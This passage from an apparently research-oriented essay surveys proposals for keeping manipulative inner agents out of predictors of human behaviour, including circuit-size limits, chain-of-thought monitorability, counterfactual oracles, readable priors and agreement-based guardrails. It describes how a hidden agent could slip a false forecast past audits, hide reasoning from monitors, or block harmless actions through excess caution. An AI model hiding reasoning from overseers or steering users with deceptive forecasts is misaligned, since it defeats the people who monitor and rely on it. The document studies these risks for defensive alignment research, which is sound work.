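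The honest hypothesis carries a penalty of 10¹⁵ bits. Someone who types 10,000 characters a day for 50 years produces about 1.5 billion bits, even at eight bits per character, so no record of one person could make up for the penalty. The predictor would instead use a cruder model that needs fewer cells. The theorem permits this because it describes only what happens eventually, and lowering β to make the result more certain also makes the wait longer.

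Because memory between episodes is unlimited, the manipulator could also avoid the penalty. A civilisation inside the hypothesis could plan between episodes and carry only its conclusion, "answer yes", into the next one. Carrying it might take no extra cells if the civilisation changed what the simulated person remembers. A false forecast would eventually lead the system to drop the hypothesis, but only after the users had acted on the forecast.

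### The smallest circuit

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines a few bits by a simple rule such as AND or OR. Unlike a program, which can repeat one instruction a billion times, a circuit needs a new gate for each step, so limiting the number of gates limits both length and computation. In 2018, Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem, such as predicting his own behaviour to some level of accuracy, could be a "daemon", meaning an agent that predicts well only while this serves its aims.

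He suspected that the smallest circuit could not be a daemon. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and during training it concludes that it should. Replacing this reasoning with the answer "yes" gives a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions and can never switch to predicting badly, so the daemon was not the smallest circuit.

Christiano had no proof and no precise definition of a daemon. He also saw that a daemon's reasoning might be mixed up with the rest of the circuit, or even cryptographically scrambled into it, so that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove. A smaller circuit might still exist, but a proof would have to show that it exists without giving an efficient way to build it.

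In the discussion under the post, one participant expected that a theorem would have to exclude problems with agents built into them. Another agreed and gave an example in which the smallest circuit trivially contains an agent. The task is to read a description of any Turing machine and print its first 10¹⁰⁰ states. If the input describes a machine that simulates a human being, the smallest circuit for the task also simulates one. But a theorem that excluded such problems would not cover predictors of people. For those predictors, one could hope to prove at most that the smallest circuit contains agents in the data but no agent that targets the predictor.

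There is some reason to think limits on computation can separate the two kinds. A program could reuse a planner with a 20-bit instruction, but a circuit needs a second set of gates. In a circuit of a million gates, specifying which two gates feed a new one takes about 40 bits, so a second planner of 1,000 gates would add about 40,000 bits to the description. The argument is weaker for the author who writes for AI readers, because an honest circuit that models that author already contains gates that plan how to influence an AI system.

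The year of thought causes the same problem as before. A circuit would need something like 10²² gates to follow it, but hardly any for that step if it answers "yes" without following it. The smallest circuit that reproduces the past record will therefore not be the one the users want.

Hubinger later argued that a smallest circuit can contain a manipulator even when the task doesn't require one. If a task is varied enough, storing a solution for every case takes more gates than a search that finds solutions when needed. The smallest circuit may then contain a search, and that search may find a manipulator. The post on speed and simplicity doesn't fully endorse the proof. Christiano found it reasonably convincing, but thought the problem might lie in the inner search, which could perhaps use the same precautions as the outer one.

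A hypothesis that has to predict many different people may contain a learner that builds a model of each new person from a small sample of their behaviour. A size limit on the whole hypothesis also limits what those inner models can compute, but it doesn't make the learner prefer the smallest model that fits. If the learner prefers models with short descriptions, the original problem could return on a smaller scale.

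### Networks without shared weights

Taylor reports that Christiano thought neural networks without weight sharing were probably benign. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and most networks use the same weights in many places. A convolutional network, for example, applies one small set of weights at every position in an image. The Game of Life also applies one rule at every cell, so a large enough convolutional network could run it, and Taylor thinks such networks share the universal prior's problem. Without sharing, training has to set separate weights for every step of the computation, which Taylor compares to a severe penalty on extra computation.

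The case for safety is fairly strong here. A manipulator could not arise the way it does in Christiano's simple universes, where a short rule is applied repeatedly. Training would have to assemble the planner piece by piece, and most of the pieces would not improve the predictions while it was being built.

But in a network of this kind, a year of thought can't arise from a repeated rule either. That much thought takes 3 × 10²² operations, so the network would need roughly that many separately learned weights, and no record of a person's behaviour contains enough information to set them. The network might learn which phrases someone tends to use, but not what they will conclude after months of mathematics. Christiano thought the question about smallest circuits had little importance of its own, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for example through weight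 sharing.

### How much current models compute without writing it down

Language models already work under a limit on computation, though nobody chose it to exclude manipulators. A standard model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. To carry out a longer chain of reasoning, it has to write intermediate steps as text and read them back. People can inspect those steps, so the computation available for a hidden plan is mainly what happens between them.

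*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this budget by the longest chain of basic operations, each depending on the one before, between one readable point and the next, so operations that can run in parallel don't lengthen it. The paper calculates upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models, from 4,490 operations for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest. The largest model's limit is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations. Under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve certain planning problems, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

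Other designs loosen the limit. In a recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next, the chain can grow in proportion to the length of the text. The chain can grow even longer, by a large margin, if the model reasons in hidden vectors instead of words. A hidden memory that persists between uses removes the limit.

These are limits on what a model could compute, and tests give a better idea of what models actually do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models it had tested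 before, the figure was at most about six minutes.

The budget also seems to grow as predictors improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better unwritten reasoning to lower perplexity in the base model, meaning more accurate prediction of text. Developers who wanted to keep the budget small might therefore have to accept a worse predictor of human text. Some changes in architecture also increase the budget. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent change at OpenAI that lets models compute for longer before each token of written reasoning.

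*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on whether limited computation keeps a model from pursuing a second aim. Many of the 13 leading models tested answered more accurately after meaningless filler text, which gave them room for computation that left no readable trace. With this extra room, one model also met a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task. The condition was simple and set by the researchers, who do not claim that filler would let a model hide a realistic plan from a monitor. Still, the result is evidence against the expectation of Bengio and colleagues that a second aim always worsens the fit when computation is limited.

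A manipulator in the sealed room has to recognise the decisive question and know which answer it wants. A person who already had the aim could probably do this in much less than 40 minutes, although competition mathematics is a poor guide to how well a model would reason about unfamiliar users. Simulating another universe and its civilisations would take far more computation than any current model does between tokens. Realistic limits on computation therefore help most against Christiano's original manipulators, who are the hardest to exclude by description length. These limits protect much less against a planner that a model of people already contains. The extra bits needed to redirect that planner may be the better defence against it.

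## The view that limits on what a hypothesis may describe can separate them

Instead of limiting a hypothesis's length or computation, designers could restrict what it describes. They could forbid certain causal links or detailed models of minds, or require every hypothesis to be a text that people can read. Each rule is meant to exclude something that hypotheses with manipulative agents need but others don't.

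### Forecasts that cannot cause the training data

Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on a neutral prior and the double penalty to keep hidden agendas out, but in their 2026 paper they also restrict the class of causal models. Some variables in these models stand for the predictor's own published forecasts. The class excludes any model in which one of these forecasts directly or indirectly causes the records that the predictor learned from.

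The predictor treats the effects of a forecast as effects of an intervention. It has to answer questions of the form "how likely is this event if we set the published forecast to 90%?" Setting the forecast can change what happens afterwards, but it is not evidence about anything earlier. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of hiding bad accounts, and the predictor publishes a high forecast of a run for 80% of banks with bad accounts and 10% of the others. Someone who sees a high forecast should raise their estimate of the chance of bad accounts to 67%, but someone who sets the forecast high by hand should leave it at 20% and consider only how depositors will react. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor this difference with toy cases in which a forecast affects the event it predicts.

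The rule hardly reduces accuracy, because the records exist before the predictor makes any forecast from them. The rule applies separately to each training run. If people react to this year's forecasts, their reactions can enter next year's data as ordinary records, and the next predictor may use the earlier forecasts to explain them. A hypothesis about depositors who follow the forecasts therefore stays in the hypothesis class.

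### Asking about an answer that nobody reads

An older approach changes the question put to the predictor without changing the hypothesis class. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) considers an Oracle that earns a reward for its answers. If its operators always switched it off before anyone read an answer, the Oracle would have no incentive to manipulate readers or to be useful. The paper's counterfactual oracle hides only a few answers, chosen at random. No person ever sees these answers, and an automatic system checks them and assigns the reward. For every other answer, the Oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before people read it. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, the expected reward is 1% of the score that the answer would earn unread. The Oracle therefore maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it.

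*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws this as two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads it, which removes the incentive to influence the real world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) hides the answer only in the world model that the system plans with, so users can still read every real answer. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues put the assumption in the question. Users ask how likely an event is, assuming that the answer will be deleted immediately. A second copy of the system can then judge whether showing people the answer would do harm.

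This assumption doesn't reduce accuracy in the sealed room, because no forecast gets in, but it does when people react to forecasts. For example, the depositors run on a bank with probability 0.1 + 0.6p, where p is the forecast probability of a run. If an unread forecast counts as p = 0, the correct forecast is 10%, but publishing it raises the probability of a run to 16%. Its expected log loss is then about 0.025 bits per bank higher than that of someone who knew the true probability.

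Assuming that nobody reads the forecast can also make manipulative hypotheses more probable. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a world in which they do is more likely to be strange in other ways. Suppose manipulative hypotheses start with a millionth of the weight, a disadvantage of about 20 bits, and the forecast goes unread in one honest world in 10,000 but in every world that the manipulators simulate. A predictor that treats "nobody read it" as evidence will raise the manipulators' share to about 1%, which removes most of that disadvantage. Treating the assumption as an intervention avoids this, because an intervention is not evidence about which world the predictor is in.

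Even then, the device gives the civilisation in Adversaria no reason to be honest. The counterfactual oracle removes an incentive created by the Oracle's reward, but the civilisation doesn't care about that reward. The civilisation wants the machine switched on, and it can work out that people do read the answers to questions that begin "assume nobody reads this". The test of changed use requires changing the facts from which the agent reasons, and a phrase in the question doesn't change them. Actually hiding one answer in a hundred does, but a false "yes" would still reach the users 99 times out of 100.

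### Influence without a causal arrow

The rule about causes has a similar gap. Suppose the author who writes for AI readers has heard about earlier predictors, expects another one, and writes a text with it in mind. The text enters the training data, and the new predictor makes a forecast. Every causal arrow runs towards the forecast, so the hypothesis obeys the rule. The same is true of Adversaria, where the inhabitants simulate our world, expect a predictor, and write data into their output channel.

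In both cases, the agents form an expectation about the predictor before it forecasts anything, and that expectation affects what the hypothesis outputs. A rule about arrows therefore cannot keep one case and exclude the other. The current rule keeps both, so it passes the accuracy test but fails the exclusion test.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* finds the same gap in questions about unread answers. Even if nobody looks at this predictor's output, other predictive models may be predicting it, and may predict that people will look. Suppose a bank uses its own predictor to guess what this one would publish, and acts on the guess. Deleting the real forecast leaves the guess in place, so what the predictor would have published still affects its accuracy. The paper therefore favors also assuming that there are no other predictors or that everyone ignores them, which takes the question even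 further from the real world.

Bengio and colleagues add two precautions in the 2025 paper. The system keeps no memory between questions, so asking the same question twice gives the same answer. Users should also avoid mentioning the system in their questions, because a hidden agent could use such details to work out its situation. This would make manipulation harder when the questions are general, but a question about whether to switch on a particular machine reveals a lot even if it never mentions the system.

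### A ban on detailed models of minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, considered a much stricter rule, under which an AI system may model minds only in ways that its designers have approved. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes such a system. A "genie" carries out limited tasks on request, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided discussing what happens inside the mind. The system could still understand material objects and technology very well.

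Arbital lists four dangers that seem to depend on detailed models of minds: simulating people so closely that the simulations are conscious, manipulating the programmers, self-improvement, and modelling distant, hostile superintelligences. The last group includes the civilisation in Adversaria, which the ban would exclude if designers could enforce it.

Banning models that plan makes a predictor of people much less accurate. Suppose the approved models of a chess player only count how often players make each kind of move, and typically give the move actually played a probability of 1/30. A model that plans ahead typically gives it 1/2. The difference is 3.9 bits per move, or about 156 bits over a game of 40 moves. Even if the planning model takes 5,000 bits to write down, its better predictions make up for its length after about 32 games, and a predictor without it falls further behind with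 each game after that.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, gives a reason to doubt that the ban would hold. He asks how to build a system that predicts everything else in the world well but cannot predict what is in your basement. Because most facts are linked to many others, a simple ban would probably lead the system to build something that is not technically a model of the basement but does the same job. In the chess example, a hypothesis could plan without describing the player's mind, by containing a theory of good moves and predicting that the player will choose one of the best.

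A theory of chess is a harmless substitute for a model of a chess player's mind. But a substitute that predicts what someone will write after a year of thought has to reason about almost anything that person might, including AI systems and their users. Such a hypothesis still contains a planner, even if it complies with the ban by never mentioning a mind.

According to Arbital, enforcing the ban properly would require the system to detect whenever it was modelling a human, or anything partly affected by humans, and switch to an approved model. Screening a whole class of programs in advance would require a test that has no loopholes and still passes enough harmless programs. Such a test is hard to build, as the Game of Life shows. Its rules and starting pattern don't refer to minds, and no general procedure can determine whether a given pattern will ever produce a certain kind of structure.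 A cautious test could reject every program that runs a whole universe, but it would also reject the honest hypotheses that start from our own physics.

In a comment on the Arbital page, Christiano wrote that he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also thought that a system that goes wrong only when it starts thinking about people probably has a deeper fault that would cause trouble in some other way.

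A ban on modelling distant civilisations would harm prediction much less. Arbital suggests that leaving them out shouldn't disturb the rest of the system's model, because no aliens are visible. Yudkowsky adds that a partial exclusion may be good enough in practice. The predictor could still represent people who believe in aliens, so it would predict ordinary human data almost as well. If designers could enforce this ban, it would remove Adversaria and the zoos, but not a hypothesis that reuses the planner from its model of people to manipulate the predictor's users, because that hypothesis involves no distant civilisation.

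A forum post, *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*, argues that a capable system would eventually remove such a ban. In the post's story, an AI system reads a science-fiction tale about a bandit whose signals may come from outside Earth, then notices that something stops it from thinking about distant superintelligences. It suspects that one of them installed the block and is posing as its creators, so it removes the block. The author admits that this is a single scenario and that there are obvious objections to generalising from it. The story also depends on a system that has aims and can rewrite itself. An exact Bayesian predictor cannot remove the ban, because a hypothesis with a prior weight of zero keeps that weight whatever the data. For such a predictor, substitutes for the banned hypotheses seem a more serious problem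 than removal of the ban.

### Hypotheses that people can read and judge

Designers could let hypotheses describe anything but require that people be able to read them. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) starts from the problem that a neural network generalises according to a strange prior, which depends on details such as which solution training finds most easily. Christiano would like the network to generalise as a sensible person would after learning everything in the data. But the data may contain billions of examples, and a person has time to read only a few pages.

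His solution is to search for the best few pages. Call the text Z. It might contain some forecasting models, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. People judge how plausible Z is before seeing the data, which gives Prior(Z). They also take one past case at a time, assume that Z is true, and say how likely each answer y to the question x would be. The search looks for the Z that maximises

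log Prior(Z) + the sum of log P(y | x, Z) over the past cases

This is the usual trade-off between prior and fit, except that human judgement, rather than description length, sets the prior. Suppose two texts fit the past equally well. One describes how the person in the sealed room weighs evidence, and readers give it a prior of one in a thousand, or about 10 bits. The other describes a distant civilisation choosing what the person appears to write, and readers give it one in a trillion, or about 40 bits. The second text would have to fit the data 30 bits better to become as probable as the first. A short program for the civilisation's universe no longer helps, because program length doesn't affect the prior.

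People can't answer every new question, so they use the chosen text to answer a random sample. A neural network learns to imitate those answers and then answers the rest of the questions, which come from the same pool. Charlie Steiner, a commenter, wondered what would stop the network from learning facts about the world that are not in the text. Christiano replied that training only rewards the network for matching what a person would say given that text, so storing facts about the data anywhere else would not increase its reward.

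Daniel Kokotajlo raised a harder problem. Suppose people answer N questions and the network then answers 10N more. A network that gives a catastrophic answer to each question with probability 1/(10N) has about a 90% chance of giving none during training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only that answers are good on average, and that very rare failures need a separate remedy. In the sealed room, only one question is decisive, so the users can avoid such a failure by reading the text and answering that question themselves.

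A reader of the text probably wouldn't predict very well what the person will conclude after a year of mathematics, because the reader would have to do much of the mathematics. Christiano acknowledged that forecasts made this way might be worse than those of someone who had practised on the data for years. He also thought finding a good text could be much harder than training an ordinary network.

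To do better, he would let Z grow into a library, or even trillions of words that a model produces on request. AI systems would debate what the library implies and quote short passages to a human judge, who would understand almost none of the library. In a later comment, he expected that a text able to compete with a neural network might have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". He worried that this might only restate the original problem. The protection came from people reading the hypothesis, but the better the hypothesis gets at prediction, the less of it they can read.

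### An Explainer that has to use words

The 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues requires part of the reasoning to be in words, though it does not ask people to approve each hypothesis. It treats measurements and proven results in the data as facts, and records almost everything else as something that someone said, with the source and date. The text by the author who writes for AI readers would therefore enter as "this author wrote the following", and an instruction in the text would have no authority over the predictor. The predictor can still learn why the author wrote the text, so the design keeps predictor-aware agents in the class while making it harder for them to pass off a claim as a fact.

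A component called the Explainer then suggests statements that might help answer a question, and the predictor gives each one a probability. Suppose the question is whether a machine will injure someone, and the Explainer suggests "the guard is missing". If the predictor gives that statement a probability of 30%, and puts the risk of injury at 60% without the guard and 5% with it, the answer is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 21.5%. The system can average over several such explanations and show them to the user. When the data record someone making a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of the claim among the possible causes of the person making it, so the predictor learns to estimate what is true as well as what people say.

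Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden agent would have trouble staying out of these explanations, because the statements have to improve the predictions and training penalises an explanation whose parts do not support its conclusion. If the predictor can put an agentic explanation into words, they expect it to appear among the Explainer's suggestions, where an auditor could find it. If explanations appeared in proportion to their weight, a manipulative hypothesis with 90% of the weight would be absent from three independent samples only one time in a thousand.

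That calculation assumes the explanation mentions the manipulator. But Adversaria, which chooses the hypothesis's answers, could supply the statement "the guard is in place" and give it a probability of 99%. An auditor would see an ordinary claim about a guard, with no sign of a civilisation behind it.

The audit still helps if someone can look at the guard. In the sealed room, the explanation might be that the person will find a certain argument convincing, which nobody can check for a year. Auditors could also ask which causal model the predictor assigns the highest probability, and Bengio and colleagues note that they could extend their language to allow such questions. But the answer would be a program, and the program for a simple universe need not mention its inhabitants.

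### Beliefs that no statement expresses

Bengio and colleagues concede that the Explainer does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the network may encode beliefs in a form that no statement can express. They describe the remaining danger as a process in the network's weights that produces coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They argue that such a process would either show up in the explanations or need many coordinated errors, though in the sealed room it would need only one.

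A predictor of people may need a lot of this unspoken knowledge. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues expect the system's theories to be readable but many of its quick judgements not to be, just as a physicist can guess how water will flow without being able to explain the guess. When no compact theory fits, the system could propose the numerical settings of a machine-learning model as its "theory", although they consider this a last resort. Predicting human behaviour may often require this, because language models predict what people write far better than any written theory does, and current models already do a good deal of reasoning without writing it out.

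The process that produces the readable texts could also be manipulated. Chantiel, another commenter on *Learning the prior*, asked how a system could learn a safe prior if it started with a manipulative one. Any agent able to influence the network through its original prior would have a reason to influence the new prior too, and to make it look safe to whoever inspects it. The only solutions Chantiel saw were a learner too limited to hide anything or tools good enough to verify that the new prior is safe.

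Bengio and colleagues avoid one source of corruption by training their predictor from scratch instead of starting with a language model that imitates people. That does not answer Chantiel, because a network with random starting weights is still more likely to learn some solutions than others, and that bias is the prior Christiano was worried about.

The objection is weaker when the text is only a few pages long. A corrupted search can select which texts to propose, but people still judge how plausible each one is and what it implies. If a thousand texts score almost equally well and ten of them support switching on the machine, the search could propose only those ten. Christiano's Z limits this freedom to some extent, because it is meant to describe a range of possibilities rather than a single theory. Careful readers should give a low prior to a text that contains a confident "yes" when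 the evidence leaves the matter open. They lose that check with a library of trillions of words, because networks that may share the same corruption would write both the library and the arguments about what it means.

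## The view that the class should stay broad and the predictor should act only on agreement

Banning some kinds of hypothesis tends either to remove accurate ones or to let other manipulative ones take the place of those banned. Some researchers would keep the whole class and change how the predictor uses it. Their predictor answers only as far as its leading hypotheses agree, and otherwise asks the person it is trying to predict. Even a manipulative hypothesis with a lot of weight then can't make the predictor give a false answer, as long as an accurate hypothesis is also among the leading ones.

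### The agreement algorithm

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, consider a program that takes over someone's work while it is still learning from them. One of their examples is a sales representative who emails clients. A bad email can end a relationship for good, so the program can't practise by making mistakes and starting again. Its hypotheses are models of how the person chooses actions. At each step, the program does the following:

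1. It works out the posterior weights using only the actions that the person chose. Its own actions are not evidence about the person.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
3. It gives each possible action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it.
4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, θ, it asks the person to choose.

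Suppose the program has kept the true hypothesis, and the person would take some action with probability p. The program takes this action unaided with probability at most p, because it uses the lowest estimate. It asks with probability θ, and the person then chooses the action with probability p, so the total is at most (1 + θ)p. An action the person would never take therefore has probability zero, whatever the other hypotheses predict, and no action becomes more than twice as likely as it would be if the person were acting.

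A manipulator can still make one option more likely when the person might choose either. Suppose the person picks between two restaurants by tossing a coin, and a manipulative hypothesis predicts the first with certainty. The program then picks the first without asking half the time and asks the person the rest of the time, which raises the first restaurant's chance from 50% to 75%. Such factors multiply over many steps. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee therefore weakens over long periods. Events that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge stay unlikely, but the limit on their probability loosens as the period gets longer.

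### A manipulator that lasts for one question

Suppose the person is next door instead of in a sealed room, and the program answers yes-or-no questions for her, with α set to 1%. Three hypotheses remain: an accurate one, a rougher model of her habits, and a manipulative one that has matched the accurate one so far and has twice its weight. Someone asks whether to switch on the machine.

| Hypothesis | Weight before | Probability of "yes" | Probability of "no" | Weight after she answers "no" |
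|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30% | 2% | 98% | 75.5% |
| Rougher | 10% | 5% | 95% | 24.4% |
| Manipulative | 60% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.15% |

An ordinary weighted average would give "yes" a probability of 61%. The agreement algorithm uses the lowest figure for each answer, 2% for "yes" and 0.1% for "no", and asks her the other 97.9% of the time. When she answers "no", the manipulative hypothesis's weight falls below the 1% threshold and the hypothesis stops affecting the answers. It can't recover by copying the accurate hypothesis again, because copying leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. If the same question comes up later, the program answers "no" without asking her 95% of the time and asks 3% of the time.

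The manipulator's initial lead makes little difference here. If it had started with 90% of the weight, and the other two had shared the rest in the same proportion, one question would still have cut its weight to just below 1%. Michael Cohen points out in the discussion under his post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that stopping a single hypothesis with n times the weight of the truth takes one question, not n.

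### How many questions

The number of manipulators is a bigger problem. If w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis and |A| is the number of possible actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

When every hypothesis is deterministic, θ is always 0 or 1, and the sum is the number of questions. Otherwise the program may keep asking questions forever, but less and less often. A step with a 10% chance of a question adds only a thousandth to the sum.

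The bound assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class. For the answers to be safe, the program must also keep that hypothesis among the leaders. The probability that it does so at every step is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99.9% if w is 1% and α is 0.001%. This holds because the inverse of the true hypothesis's posterior weight does not rise on average when the data come from that hypothesis. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this inverse to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a price has at most one chance in a thousand of ever rising a thousandfold.

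So α should be well below w, but w is hard to estimate, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general method for doing so. A small α also makes the bound on the number of questions enormous. They suggest letting the person choose every action for a while at the start, so that the true hypothesis has more weight by the time the program takes over.

The program may ask far less often than the bound allows. In the paper's toy example, a travel agent picks restaurants for three clients, who leave if the choices clearly don't match their tastes. The program starts with 531,441 hypotheses about the agent and sets α at 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked about 487 questions per run, or roughly one for every 25 recommendations, and no client left. The bound for this example is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ questions if the hypotheses start with equal weights. But the example included no manipulative hypotheses.

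In the discussion under Cohen's post, Christiano described a case in which the program has to ask many questions. There are N hypotheses, one of them true, and N dangerous decisions. On one decision, all the false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single false hypothesis disagrees with the rest. The program can't tell in advance which decision is which, so it has to ask about all N. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, that could mean a million questions, whereas 20 would be enough if each answer eliminated half of the remaining hypotheses.

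Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, replied with a rule that ignores small disagreements. The rule assumes that manipulative hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. The program starts by dropping every hypothesis with a weight below δ. In the simplest case, each remaining hypothesis predicts "yes" or "no" with certainty. The program gives an answer if the total weight of the hypotheses predicting it exceeds that of the hypotheses predicting the other answer by more than ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts the other answer. Otherwise it asks.

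When the margin is larger than ε, removing all the manipulators could not change the answer. When the program does ask, the two sides are nearly equal, so each question at first eliminates about half the remaining weight. Once the remaining weight is close to ε, each question still eliminates at least one hypothesis, with weight δ or more. The total number of questions is roughly

log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

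If ε is 0.1% and δ is one in a million, this comes to about 1,010 questions. Christiano agreed with the count for people whose behaviour is fully predictable. For people who behave partly at random, he expected a count closer to the square of ε/δ, because a manipulator could then deviate by shifting probabilities slightly.

He also thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would require more questions than any person could answer. If the shortest manipulative program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, there should be about 2¹⁰⁰ manipulative programs no longer than the honest one, since anyone can pad a short program with useless bits. This weakens the point that one question stops one manipulator, because when manipulative programs have much more weight than the honest one, there tend to be many of them.

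Cohen guessed that the honest program would be shorter, which fits Cohen and Hutter's later argument for the safety of imitation. Christiano replied that a program that works out a model of the person and then runs it could be shorter than the model itself.

### The worst case over plausible theories

The same idea can limit harm when nobody is available to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this in a 2024 paper with a committee of experts, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could be wrong about whether an action is dangerous, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct expert's.

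They prove two versions of this. In the simpler one, each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. The predictor multiplies each theory's posterior weight by the probability of harm under that theory, and picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the true theory has the largest weight. A different theory can then have the largest product only if it gives a higher probability of harm than the true theory does, so the chosen theory's estimate is an upper limit on the true probability of harm. Nobody knows how much data is enough, though, and a manipulator that waits for one decisive bit violates the assumption that the distribution stays the same.

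The other version drops that assumption and takes the highest estimate of the probability of harm among the hypotheses that the agreement algorithm would keep. With probability at least about 1 − α/w, the true probability of harm never exceeds this estimate.

This does much better than the safety check based on an average, which failed once the manipulator was a little over three bits ahead. Even if the manipulator is ten bits ahead, an honest hypothesis with the remaining 0.1% of the weight stays in the set if α is 0.01%. The check then uses the honest hypothesis's 20% estimate of harm and blocks the action.

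The drawback is that any hypothesis in the set can block an action. A manipulator that wants the machine turned off only has to predict that the machine will injure someone. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, and note that some simple theories may treat harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data the system has.

Their experiment shows how much the guardrail's performance depends on α. A simulated agent chose repeatedly among ten options with unknown payoffs, and the game ended in an explosion if a payoff was too high. Over 10,000 games, a guardrail with α close to 1 rarely rejected an option, and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it rejected almost everything, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. Values in between did about as well as ordinary averaging. The experiment included no manipulative hypotheses, so it measures how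 much caution reduces the agent's payoff but not how well it protects against manipulators.

### Harm that occurs and harm that someone records

Bengio and colleagues also describe two theories that ordinary data cannot distinguish. In one, a variable is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other, it is 1 when the records show harm. As long as the records are accurate, the theories make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights never changes.

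Suppose an AI system proposes to disconnect the injury log and then start the machine. The theory about actual harm might give a 20% chance of injury, while the theory about recorded harm gives zero. The average could be near zero if the second theory had most of the weight, but the worst case is 20%. With a small enough α, both theories stay in the set until the recording first fails. If the true theory counts tampering with the log as harmful, the system can avoid the first instance of tampering.

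After a failure, the evidence favors the wrong theory. If someone is injured and the log stays empty, the true theory might have given the empty log a probability of 1% and the other theory 99%. The true theory then loses more than six bits relative to the other because it was right about the injury. A few such cases could remove the true theory from the set.

Neither theory has to contain an agent. The worst-case rule doesn't require anyone to decide which hypotheses are manipulative, a considerable advantage over restrictions that depend on recognising a manipulator inside a long program.

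### Getting the true hypothesis within reach

Both methods fail if the true hypothesis has too little weight to stay in the set. A comment under *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* therefore divides the problem into two tiers. First, the designers have to give the true hypothesis a weight comparable to that of the manipulators. Then the system has to handle the disagreement between the true hypothesis and the manipulators.

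For the first tier, the commenter suggests letting hypotheses refer to the predictor's own source code while adding little to their description length. An honest hypothesis could then specify a location as "where this code is running" instead of giving coordinates. The coordinates took about 350 bits in the earlier estimate, while choosing one of a thousand places where the code runs takes ten. The aliens in Taylor's zoos could run copies of the code too, so this would not remove their advantage. The commenter also suggests letting hypotheses use models of physics, or the rules that connect physics to the predictor's inputs, for few extra bits.

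Kosoy later proposed a prior that penalises those connecting rules for being hard to compute but not for being long. Christiano was wary of trying to write down the right prior, because manipulators might exploit any remaining flaw. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless, because a prior biased towards the wrong sort of universe would favour manipulators from such universes, and they would tend to share the bias and aim at the wrong targets.

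The second tier concerns a system that learns a person's goals from their behaviour. Manipulative hypotheses lose weight when they make false predictions, so they can't disagree with the true one all the time. The commenter suggests that the system should largely ignore the periods for which its predictions are uncertain, and learn what the person is trying to achieve in the other periods. It would learn intermediate goals, such as keeping options open, and might miss what the person ultimately wants. A reply compares this to "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner may decline to answer but must be accurate when it does answer.

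Kosoy's formula connects the two tiers. If the manipulators together outweigh the true hypothesis by ten bits, ε/δ is about 1,000. A patient person could answer that many questions, but each further bit doubles the number.

### When asking does not help

Everything so far assumes that the true hypothesis is in the class. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) argues that this is unrealistic for predictors of people. It gives a deliberately low estimate that a class containing an exact copy of one person's brain would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues accept that no computer model will match a person exactly, and hope that a good approximation is enough.

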